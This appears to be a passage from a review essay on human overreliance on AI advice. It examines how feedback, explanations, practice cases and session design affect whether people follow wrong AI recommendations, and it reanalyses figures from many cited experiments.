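Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can raise overreliance even when people see the correct answer to every case. The effect might still be larger when people never see an answer. Researchers often withhold feedback to keep people's opinion of the AI stable or to imitate decisions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Explanations have raised overreliance in some of these experiments, lowered it in others and left it unchanged in others, which suggests that hidden outcomes are not the main reason explanations mislead people. Whether people can check the AI's answer for themselves seems to matter more.

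### Three practice cases

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide whether to lend money to applicants on a lending website. An AI recommended lending or refusing. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw how much weight the AI gave to features such as income and credit score. A third group saw the profit or loss the AI predicted for each choice. These forecasts, which the researchers call "predicted outcomes", are a kind of explanation, not feedback.

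Participants learned the correct decision after each of three practice cases, one of which the AI got wrong. They then judged 12 more applicants without feedback, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Participants followed its wrong advice 62.0% of the time with a recommendation alone, 62.5% with feature weights and 70.9% with predicted outcomes.

Jakubik and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that predicted outcomes also raised acceptance of right advice, from about 80% to 84%. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice therefore narrowed from about 18 points to 13, which means people were worse at telling the two apart. But with about forty people in each group, the nine-point rise in overreliance has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so it could be due to chance.

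People can learn very little about an AI's accuracy from three practice cases, so participants who began by overestimating the AI had little chance to correct their estimate. The ideal learner from earlier starts out expecting 90% accuracy, as if they had already seen the AI get nine of ten cases right. After two right answers and one wrong one, they would expect 85%, still well above the AI's true accuracy of 67% in this experiment. If the feedback had continued through the other 12 cases, their estimate would have fallen to 76%.

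### Mistakes that people can see for themselves

People can learn more from a few practice cases when the AI's mistakes have a visible sign. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI recommended an exit, and some participants also saw the AI's path to it highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

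Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. Vasconcelos and colleagues included the practice because people in their pilot study had behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. They gave no feedback in the main part because they didn't want people's judgement of the AI to keep changing.

People who worked on easy and medium mazes did 10 practice mazes with the AI, which was wrong on two, and then 30 test mazes, on which it was wrong six times. Hard mazes took longer, so people in that group did only 5 practice mazes and 15 test mazes.

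The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on hard ones. The researchers attribute this to the effort involved. In a small maze, finding the exit takes little more work than checking the AI's path. A hard maze has 2,500 squares, so solving it alone is slow and people are tempted to accept whatever the AI recommends. With the path highlighted, they only need to check whether it crosses a wall.

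Their other experiments support this account. When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to check, people followed more wrong advice than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed any wrong advice. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

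Like feedback, the highlighted path lets people see whether the AI is right, but they see it before they decide. The practice may have helped too. Someone who sees one wrong answer with a path through a wall can learn what to look for in every later maze, whereas people can't learn such a rule from one bad loan recommendation. But everyone had the practice, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. Few real explanations reveal an error this plainly, and a language model's argument for a wrong answer usually doesn't.

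Another experiment without feedback found the opposite pattern for difficulty. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose the profession of the person described from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced its suggestion. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about the profession when they had no help.

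On easy biographies, people followed wrong advice less often when they saw the highlighted words. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people followed wrong advice slightly more often with highlights than without. This change with difficulty was only just statistically significant, and not significant when Zhang and colleagues analyzed accuracy instead of agreement with the AI.

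The two results are compatible because the tasks are hard in different ways. Anyone can check a highlighted path through a maze, however large the maze is. But when a biography could describe either a physician or a surgeon, highlighting the words that led the AI to answer "surgeon" doesn't show whether that answer is right. People can use the highlights to catch a mistake only if they already have a good idea of the answer. Feedback should therefore matter most for judgements like this, where people have no other way to discover that the AI was wrong.

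### How closely people read the reasons

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants judged 15 students, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about four of them. The researchers gave no feedback after each case because they thought it would influence trust in the AI.

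Some versions of the experiment included a hidden instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Their accuracy was similar to that of people who did the task in a laboratory, so they weren't simply careless. But the AI's advice in that case agreed with everyone's first answer, and people spent only about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that didn't.

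This habit saves time, but it hides the mistakes that a person and the AI share. Someone who gets a case wrong and sees the AI agree will probably move on without reading the reasons, and only feedback would then reveal the error.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a paragraph of text as with a bare recommendation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Both estimates are very uncertain. The text and charts also came from a second round of the experiment, which used a different AI model whose errors may have been more or less convincing for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

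The text seems to have been most persuasive for people with no previous experience of AI. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. People with experience switched 51% and 37% of the time. Spillner and colleagues could not tell whether experienced users understood the explanations better or were just more sceptical.

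In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) report on 298 people who did the same task, again without feedback until they saw their score at the end. About half were apparently participants from the 2025 paper, since the group sizes match. Some participants saw the three facts about each student that best supported the AI's prediction, but these explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

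Having people answer before they saw the advice did raise overreliance, increasing the odds of following wrong advice by nearly 60%. Researchers had hoped for the opposite, because people who have already thought about a case should be harder to mislead. Asking for a first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues do to measure switching, may therefore change how much people rely on the AI.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested what people remembered from an explanation to see whether they had taken it in. Participants compared pairs of meals, deciding, for example, which contained more fat. Three questions relied on each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned. Participants got feedback on the first and third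 questions. When the help came from an AI, the researchers withheld feedback on the second to imitate decisions where nobody knows the right answer.

An AI recommendation with a one-sentence explanation improved people's answers immediately, but they learned little from it. On a scale where 1 means closing the whole gap to a perfect score, they gained 0.21, compared with 0.19 for facts where they saw only "Correct" or "Not quite" after answering. When they saw the same explanation after answering and were also told whether they had been right, they gained 0.33.

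People could also learn without feedback if they had to work out the answer themselves. In a later experiment, the AI gave an explanation but no recommendation, and participants gained 0.34. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a ready-made answer lets people skip the thinking that learning requires.

These experiments can't measure overreliance, because the AI was always right. They measure what people learned about food, and someone could learn a lot about that without learning when to distrust an AI. The results are still relevant to overreliance, because people who barely take in the AI's reasons are unlikely to notice which kinds of reasons come with mistakes.

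### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

When people can't see outcomes, they can still compare the AI's answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with thirty speed-dating cases. Participants predicted whether someone would want to see their date again, saw an AI's prediction with no explanation, and could then change their answer.

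The researchers chose the first twenty cases from those that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. The popular answer was sometimes wrong. The AI agreed with it in 40%, 70% or all of these cases, depending on the group. Everyone then judged the same ten additional cases. The more often the AI had agreed with people's confident answers, the more they relied on it in these ten cases.

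In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first twenty cases that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants' reliance then depended mostly on this figure, and their earlier agreement with the AI no longer mattered, even though they weren't told which cases the AI had got right.

Judging an adviser by agreement is often sensible, especially if people give more weight to the cases they feel sure about. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people can use their confidence this way when they get no feedback. The user in the earlier example, who went by agreement on all the beer reviews, underrated the AI by 12 points. But suppose that user is right in 95% of the cases they feel sure about, and the AI is right in 84% of them, as it is overall. The user and the AI would agree in about 81% of those cases, so going by those cases alone, the user would underrate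 the AI by only about three points.

The method fails when people are confident and wrong. If the same user were right in only 60% of the cases they felt sure about, they would agree with the AI in 57% of them and would badly underrate it. Mistakes that the user and the AI share make the AI look better than it is. Pescetelli and Yeung found that trust became distorted when people's errors were correlated with their advisers'. Lu and Yin warn that people may therefore rely too much on an AI that shares their biases and too little on one that could correct them.

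Agreement is also a poor guide to the AI's accuracy when people aren't very good at the task. In the student experiments, participants' first answers were right about two thirds of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, participants and the AI would agree in only about 58% of cases, so anyone judging the AI by agreement would think it much less accurate than it was. This may be one reason participants whose first answer was wrong rejected the AI's correct advice about half the time.

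Agreement doesn't help a user tell good advisers from bad when both kinds agree with the user equally often, as they did in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues.

### Whether long experiments make people complacent

People may also rely more on an AI because they get tired of checking it. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, point out that experiments that found overreliance often gave people twenty to fifty cases in a row. If long runs make people complacent, that complacency would counteract anything they learned from feedback.

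To test this, the researchers asked 47 people to identify the professions in fifty biographies with an AI's help. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one AI error in each block, to track overreliance throughout. Some participants did all fifty in one session, while others did one block at a time with at least an hour between blocks. In each group, some people saw highlighted words along with the AI's recommendations and others saw only its recommendations. The paper mentions no feedback.

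Among people who did everything in one session, overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, according to Zhang and colleagues' fitted trend. Time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

Shorter sessions with breaks did not clearly reduce overreliance. It still rose from about 58% to 71% among people who saw highlights, but fell slightly, from 56% to 51%, among those who saw recommendations alone. The effect of the highlights on overreliance therefore grew from about 2 percentage points to 20.

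Here the explanation effect grew over time. If it tends to grow when people get no feedback, then feedback that only kept it constant would still help. A study in which everyone got feedback would miss that benefit.

But the evidence is weak. Each of the four groups had only about a dozen people, so one person's answer could change a group's overreliance in a block by about eight percentage points. Neither explanations nor breaks had a significant effect on each person's average over all fifty biographies.

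It is also unclear whether complacency caused the rise, because people may have come to trust the AI as they got used to it. The breaks were meant to separate these two explanations, but participants complained about the number of sessions, so the version with breaks may have been just as tiresome as the one without.

Overreliance does not always rise without feedback. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people became harder to mislead over ten questions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback showed no consistent change over their first four questions. But these series were much shorter, and both involved conversation, which may have kept people more alert than a long series of similar biographies.

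### Comparing experiments with and without feedback

The table shows when participants got feedback in each experiment that used explanations, and how the explanations affected reliance on wrong advice.

| Experiment | Feedback | AI's accuracy | Effect of explanations on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakubik and colleagues | Correct decision after three practice cases, then none for 12 cases | 67% | Up 9 points with predicted outcomes (possibly chance), no change with feature weights |
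| Vasconcelos and colleagues, first experiment | Right or wrong after each practice maze, then none for 15 or 30 mazes | 80% | Down on hard mazes, no clear change on easy or medium ones |
| Gajos and Mamykina | After questions without AI help, none after questions with it | 100% | None measured, because the AI was never wrong |
| Spillner and colleagues, 2025 | None after each case | 73% | More switching to the AI with text and charts, for right and wrong advice combined |
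| Spillner and colleagues, 2026 | Only a total score at the end | 73% | No clear change |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | None mentioned | 80% | No clear change on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | None | 74% | Down on easy biographies, but not on hard ones |

Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes after only a few practice cases, so explanations can do this without continuous feedback.

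But comparing these experiments with ones that gave feedback throughout can't show how much difference feedback makes. Explanations raised overreliance by nine points in the loan experiment, where feedback stopped after practice, and by roughly six points on beer reviews, where it continued throughout. That three-point difference could come from the task or the type of explanation instead of the feedback. In the loan experiment alone, showing feature weights instead of predicted outcomes removed almost all of the increase, even though the feedback was the same. Changing the size of the maze made a similar difference.

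In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled results from many experiments and found that explanations improved performance only slightly compared with AI advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. But performance can stay the same while overreliance changes, so pooling performance results doesn't show whether overreliance fell. In the loan experiment, accuracy was between 65% and 67% in all three groups, because people who saw predicted outcomes followed more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so differences in study quality could be mistaken for effects of feedback.

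Comparing two experiments with identical tasks and explanations could still be misleading if the AI was right more often in one than in the other. This is because feedback had opposite effects for good and bad advisers in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues.

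## Whether users learn to tell good explanations from misleading ones

Feedback can teach people which explanations to distrust only if explanations of wrong advice look different from explanations of right advice, and users notice the difference and connect it with the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues make a similar point about feedback in general. They argue that people struggle to learn from it when a case has no features that predict the outcome, or only ones that are hard to interpret.

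Misleading explanations written by a language model often have no clear sign that gives them away, because the model can produce almost as convincing an argument for a wrong answer as for a right one. When errors do have a clear, recurring sign, people can learn it from feedback within a few dozen cases. But there is little direct evidence that users learn to judge explanations. Much of what looks like this skill could come from learning how often the AI is right, or from getting better at the task itself.

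### Whether explanations look different when the AI is wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked about 125 people to judge whether an AI had correctly answered hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow the reasoning but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement and got no feedback during the task.

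One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the full reasoning trace, the text the model generates before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots display. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct, and a fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

The last two columns of the table show how often participants said the reasoning helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. These figures are calculated from the percentages Palod and colleagues report.

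| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Found helpful when the AI was right | Found helpful when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60% | 54% | 6 | – | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 62% | 51% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 66% | 62% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 | 84% | 82% |
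| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 | 76% | 69% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. Their figures don't support this well. People accepted wrong answers equally often with full traces and with answers alone, and they told right answers from wrong ones as well with traces as with two-sided explanations. The groups were also small. For wrong answers, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least 14 points, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance.

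Participants rated one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% overall), but these explanations had no connection to how it had done so. A different model wrote them afterwards from the question and the answer alone, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. The instructions were the same for right and wrong answers, and participants found the explanations about equally helpful in both cases. Their sense of having understood was therefore almost useless for judging whether the AI was right.

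Full traces differed a little more, but participants behaved as if the difference were much larger. They accepted 87% of the answers whose trace they found helpful and 36% of the others. The AI was actually right in 55% and 44% of those cases. (They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.)

Feedback could correct this only slowly. Someone who saw the outcome every time would typically need about 300 cases to distinguish a difference between 55% and 44% from chance. There would be almost no difference to detect with the one-sided explanations. Users could at most learn to ignore how convincing those explanations feel, which would shrink the explanation effect without improving discrimination.

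Two-sided explanations might give users more to learn from. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed only mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. If the answer had been wrong, the objections could have pointed to a real mistake in the working. Users might then learn to worry about specific objections and ignore hypothetical ones. But this works only if the model that writes the objections can find the error, and a model that could do so reliably could be used to correct the answer instead.

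This fits two other findings. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-5.1's reasons did not have a reliably larger effect when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments were more effective than false ones only when people were already confident of the truth.

### Predicting the AI and catching its errors

People may also fail to learn because they can't work out how an explanation relates to the AI's decision. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested this with line graphs, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A graph's class depended on whether a certain short stretch contained a peak or a dip. The rest of the line varied about as much, so participants needed the AI's highlighting to know where to look. The highlighting did not show which class the AI had chosen.

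The researchers made explanations less correct by shifting the highlighting so that it covered less of the correct stretch. The table shows how each group did on the no-feedback test after training.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions in the test | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
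| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

During training, only the group with fully correct highlighting was reliably above chance, but the researchers calculated each point on the training curve from all the trials up to then, so early guesses lowered the later figures. The 85% group had learned something too, since it averaged 62.5% on the test, well above chance. The 70% group scored just above chance.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Only some participants learned the pattern from feedback and fully correct highlighting. Of the 51 in that group, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test graphs correctly, while many of the others were near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 75% right.

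People were poor judges of their own learning. Participants in the 55% group did about as well as chance over 20 rounds with feedback, but 37% of them still agreed afterward that they understood how the AI worked. Among those who saw fully correct highlighting, 59% agreed.

This experiment didn't test whether people can tell good explanations from bad ones, because each participant saw highlighting of only one quality level. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so participants couldn't learn to catch its errors.

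Predicting an AI's answer is a different skill from catching its errors. Suppose an AI calls every beer review that contains the word "smooth" positive. A user who has worked this out can predict its answer to any such review, but that doesn't help when the AI's advice already shows the answer. The user needs to recognize when the rule fails, for example when a reviewer complains that a beer is too smooth. A user who knows the rule knows where to look for errors, but still has to understand the review to spot one.

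*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) tested how well people could predict the behavior of an AI that answered questions about photographs. Each of the 280 participants got a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the AI would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the first 50 images, some participants learned after each prediction what the AI had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

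| | Without feedback in training | With feedback in training | Simple rule for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether the AI would be right | 62.7% | about 76% | 58.3% (always guess that it is right) |
| Predicting its exact answer | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (always guess its most common answer to that question) |

Feedback therefore improved both skills, but explanations did not improve either. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a chart of the AI's confidence in its top five answers and two kinds of map that marked the parts of the image it relied on. These made no significant difference, whether participants saw them alongside feedback, only during training, or only in the test without any feedback.

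The researchers also trained simple programs to predict when the AI would be wrong, and the results suggest why the explanations didn't help. A program that used the AI's confidence in its top five answers was right 61.4% of the time, barely better than always guessing that the AI was right. A program that used the AI's confidence in all 1,000 possible answers was right 81% of the time. So the confidence chart left out nearly all of the useful information, and even an attentive user could have learned little from it.

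One kind of map was more promising. A program that used this map and the wording of the question reached 73%, compared with 65% for a program that used ordinary image features instead. The maps therefore seem to have contained a sign of failure that participants missed. But the programs learned from a large dataset, while participants had only 50 images. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

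Participants may have got better at predicting the AI's failures by learning whether it was usually right on their question, rather than by learning to recognise difficult images. Each participant saw only one question, and some questions were probably much harder for the AI than others. Suppose it was right 90% of the time on three of the seven questions and 35% of the time on the other four. It would then be right about 59% of the time overall, close to the real figure. Someone who learned only whether it was usually right on their question would predict its failures with 76% accuracy, which is as well as participants did with feedback.

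Predictions of the AI's exact answer are better evidence that people learned something specific, because participants who got feedback did much better than they could have by always guessing its most common answer. They noticed, for example, that the AI was bad at detailed counting and that it judged the number of people from the general layout of the scene. A user who knew this could discount the AI's count whenever they saw a crowd.

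### Learning the task instead of the AI

People can also get better at rejecting wrong advice by getting better at the task, without learning anything about the AI. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this by asking 100 people to tell apart four species of black bird. Participants took an eight-photograph test, identified 16 birds with an AI's help, then took another eight-photograph test. The AI misidentified half of the 16 birds, and participants got no feedback on any of them.

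One group saw only the AI's answers. The other also saw labelled photographs of the species the AI had chosen and of the most similar birds from another species. The labels were correct even when the AI's answer was wrong, so they gave participants reliable information about the task. If the AI answered "grackle" but the bird looked more like the labelled crows, a participant could overrule the AI without knowing anything about its weaknesses.

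On average, people who saw the photographs got 0.63 more birds right in the second test than in the first, while the other group got 0.19 fewer right. Those with photographs also more often kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong (75% of the time, compared with 65%) and more often switched from a wrong one when the advice was right (66%, compared with 58%), but neither difference was statistically significant.

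Participants who learned more also resisted wrong advice more often. The simple correlation was weak (0.18), but the link was clearly significant once Schemmer and colleagues controlled for how much each person knew at the start. Learning may not have caused the resistance, because attentive people might both learn more and check the AI more carefully.

Still, users can probably learn the task more easily than they can learn when the AI is wrong. In the beer experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants could learn something about judging reviews from each of the fifty correct answers, but only eight showed the AI making a mistake. Knowing the task better also helps people with any AI, while a sign that one model is wrong may disappear when the developer updates that model. But many users turn to an AI because they can't learn the task in a reasonable time.

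Learning the task also makes it harder to measure what feedback teaches users about explanations. Users who understand the task better will be surer of their correct answers and less likely to give them up, so even the relative self-reliance ratio can improve without users learning anything about the AI or its explanations.

### Training people to find faults in explanations

Designers could also train people to criticise explanations. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this with 234 people whose task was to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants judged ten reviews, and later another ten, using an AI's advice and highlighted words. The AI was right about 80% of the reviews in each set.

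Between the two sets, three of the four groups did a "debugging" exercise on eight reviews. They corrected highlights they thought were wrong and said whether the AI's answer was right. After each review, they learned whether the answer was right and which highlights they should have changed. The fourth group instead judged eight more reviews without feedback.

The exercise didn't help people tell right advice from wrong. Afterwards, the people who did it switched to right advice less often (30% of the time, down from 38%) and resisted wrong advice slightly less often (61%, down from 64%). Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

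The exercise may not have caused the decline. He and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared all four groups, including the one without the exercise. The session took 51 minutes on average, so people may have been tired by the second set. Each set contained only two wrong recommendations, so the figures for wrong advice are very noisy.

Participants had little chance to learn from the training reviews which explanations to distrust. Four of the eight explanations were informative, meaning that they helped a reader find the correct answer, and four were not. The AI was right on two reviews in each group, so in training there was no link between poor explanations and wrong answers.

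The exercise may have taught people to rely on the AI less, because the AI was right on only half of the training reviews, compared with 80% of the others. The clearest change was in the group that saw the AI's mistakes first. Their rate of switching to right advice fell from 43% to 29%, while their resistance to wrong advice hardly changed (59% before and 61% after). If the exercise was responsible, it made them warier without making them better at finding errors. Training with an unusual number of errors may give people a lot of practice at spotting them, but it also makes errors seem more common than they are.

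### A related skill that people did learn from feedback

People can learn to make subtle judgements about text when every case gives them a useful comparison. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts. In each pair, a person had written one text and GPT-4o the other, and participants had to say which was which. About half of them saw the correct answer after every pair.

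People who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. According to the fitted trend, people with feedback went from being right a little over half the time to about three quarters of the time during the experiment, while the others did not improve.

Feedback seems to have helped partly by correcting many people's mistaken assumption that the text they found easier to read must be the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were about eight times as high when the easier text was the human one as when it was not. With feedback, they were only about three times as high, so people had come to rely less on readability.

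Feedback also changed how participants' confidence related to their accuracy. Without feedback, they were least accurate when they felt most certain, answering correctly less than half the time. Participants who received feedback were much more accurate when they felt that certain.

A user learning to stop trusting fluent explanations faces a similar problem, because a pleasant quality of the text is a poor guide there too. But the participants here had a much easier task. Each trial showed them one text of each kind side by side, so they saw 17 examples of AI writing in 17 trials. Someone who works with an AI that is right 84% of the time would need about 106 cases to see 17 wrong recommendations, and would never see good and bad explanations of the same case side by side. GPT-4o's writing also had recurring habits that people could learn to recognise. A language model's explanations for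 wrong answers may have no such habits, because it explains right answers in the same style.

### Whether users learn the signs or only an average

The best evidence that users can learn comes from experiments in which a simple cue appeared often, such as the confidence score in Li and Steyvers's experiment. The Czech participants learned a less obvious distinction in 17 trials. People who predicted answers about photographs learned specific patterns in the AI's behavior and applied them to new images. So people can learn more from outcomes than just how often an AI is right.

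However, none of these participants had to judge an AI's reasons, which are harder to learn from because they change with every case. When a sign of error does repeat, as with the maze paths that went through walls, people may be able to see the error without feedback.

It is also much easier to learn the AI's average accuracy than to learn to spot misleading explanations, because every case helps users estimate the average, while only the errors show what a misleading explanation looks like. Users must also remember the explanations well enough to compare them, and many people barely read them. Spillner and colleagues found that most participants missed an instruction hidden in an explanation.

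General experience with AI doesn't seem to teach users to tell good explanations from misleading ones. In the same experiment, people who had used AI before still switched to wrong advice 59% of the time when it came with a bar chart, though the groups were small, so the exact figure is uncertain.

People's habits may also form too early for slow learning to matter. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) had people spend 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The researchers could predict with more than 90% accuracy whether someone would be in the more overreliant half of the group on later puzzles, using only whether that person had followed two deliberately wrong recommendations. Feedback would therefore have to overcome habits that are already visible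 after two errors, though the study doesn't show that people ignore feedback.

Most users of explained advice probably learn how often the AI is right on average, along with something about the task. They may learn to distrust particular explanations if the AI has an obvious, recurring flaw, such as being unable to count crowds. Users seem to learn much less from a language model's fluent arguments, at least when they can't check the arguments themselves.

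An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying whether poor explanations coincide with AI errors. Two groups would see the same number of poor explanations and the same number of AI errors, with feedback after each case. Most of the poor explanations would come with wrong advice in the first group, but they would be spread evenly over right and wrong advice in the second. If people learn only the AI's average accuracy or the task itself, both groups should change in the same way. If they learn to read the explanations, discrimination should improve more in the first group. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* proposes a similar next step, in which the AI's decisions and explanations can be right or wrong independently.

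## Studies over several sessions and with delayed or noisy outcomes

Most of the experiments described so far took place in a single sitting, and any feedback was usually a clear answer straight after each decision. People who use AI at work return to it for months. They may learn how a decision turned out only weeks later, or only for some decisions, and good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. In studies of these conditions, people adjust their overall reliance from session to session, but they also draw the wrong conclusions from unclear outcomes. Few of these studies vary explanations, and none of the larger multi-session studies below measures whether the effect of explanations fades.

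### Three sessions in one week

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, built a housing search website and had 201 people use it in three sessions, two days apart, with two searches in each. Each search offered 12 houses, only one of which met all the requirements, such as a rent limit. Participants could click a button to see the system's suggestion and then either submit it or open the listing and check it against the requirements. They earned 25 pence for each correct house.

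Within each session, the system was either right in both searches or wrong in both. The eight groups covered every possible sequence across the three sessions. The researchers didn't vary explanations, and they don't describe any message telling participants whether they had chosen correctly. But participants could discover an error by checking the house, much as people in the maze experiment could see a path go through a wall.

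Many participants seem to have checked the suggestions, since those who looked at one submitted it 62% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong. The table shows how these rates depended on participants' earlier experience. Its figures are for the third session and combine the two searches that Tolmeijer and colleagues report separately.

| Advice in the first two sessions | Right suggestions submitted in the third | Wrong suggestions submitted in the third |
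|---|---|---|
| Always right | 86% | 11% |
| Always wrong | 70% | 13% |

Two sessions of good advice made people more likely to accept correct suggestions but not incorrect ones, though each figure behind this comparison comes from only 15 to 37 decisions. Bad advice mostly made people stop looking at the suggestions. In the group that always got wrong advice, the share who looked fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. So a good track record need not lead to overreliance if people can easily check the advice.

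Participants also rated their trust after each session. Trust fell significantly when a session of wrong advice followed a session of right advice. When two sessions of right advice followed a wrong one, trust rose after each. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that trust develops slowly, because ratings also tended to drift up or down when the system's accuracy stayed the same. The evidence for this is weak, since none of those drifts was statistically significant and a single session with two searches was enough to change trust clearly.

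### Whether early or late errors matter more

Tolmeijer and colleagues also conclude that first impressions last. People who got right advice only in the first session reported higher average trust over the three sessions than people who got it only in the third. But an early success has more ratings left to influence. Suppose that trust starts at 50%, then moves halfway to 100% after a session of right advice and halfway to zero after a session of wrong advice:

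| Advice in the three sessions | Trust after the first | After the second | After the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, wrong | 75% | 38% | 19% | 44% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 25% | 13% | 56% | 31% |

This rule gives the most weight to the latest session, but the group with the good start still has the higher average. The difference that Tolmeijer and colleagues found could arise in the same way, so it doesn't show that people give extra weight to their first experience. Order also made no significant difference among the groups that got correct advice in two of the three sessions.

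In a single-session experiment, late errors reduced trust in an AI more than early ones. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for threats or moderators looking for images harmful to children. Participants watched an AI classify 14 images. Depending on the group, the AI wrongly flagged a harmless image at the start, at the end, at a random point or never. The mistake was either mild or severe.

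Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. The average was 3.01 if the error came last and 3.11 if it came first. When the error came last, trust averaged 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. The drop in trust after late, severe errors was clear only in the military version. When the researchers left out people who had seen no error, the effect of timing was only just statistically significant.

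An ideal learner would ignore the order, because the AI got 13 of the 14 images right in every group that saw an error. But people who rate an AI immediately after a serious mistake have had no chance to see it do better afterwards. The halfway rule would also produce this result, since it gives the latest experience the most weight. The two experiments therefore need not contradict each other, because one averaged ratings from the whole week and the other took a single rating at the end.

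Freel and colleagues measured only stated trust, not reliance. Nourani and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring overreliance, in an experiment with an AI that explained itself. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of the field, people who saw the system's strengths first made significantly more errors because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated the system. Most users of an accurate AI will see its strengths first. But this finding about order doesn't show whether explanations made the first impression harder to correct.

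### Outcomes for only some of the cases

A lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Users in that position have to judge the AI from the cases whose answers they know and decide how far to trust it on the rest. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied how people do this. They showed 150 people pictures of animals and another 150 pictures of shapes, and a simulated AI named the animal or shape in each picture. Half of the pictures showed familiar animals or shapes, such as a horse or a circle. The others showed obscure animals, such as a markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented.

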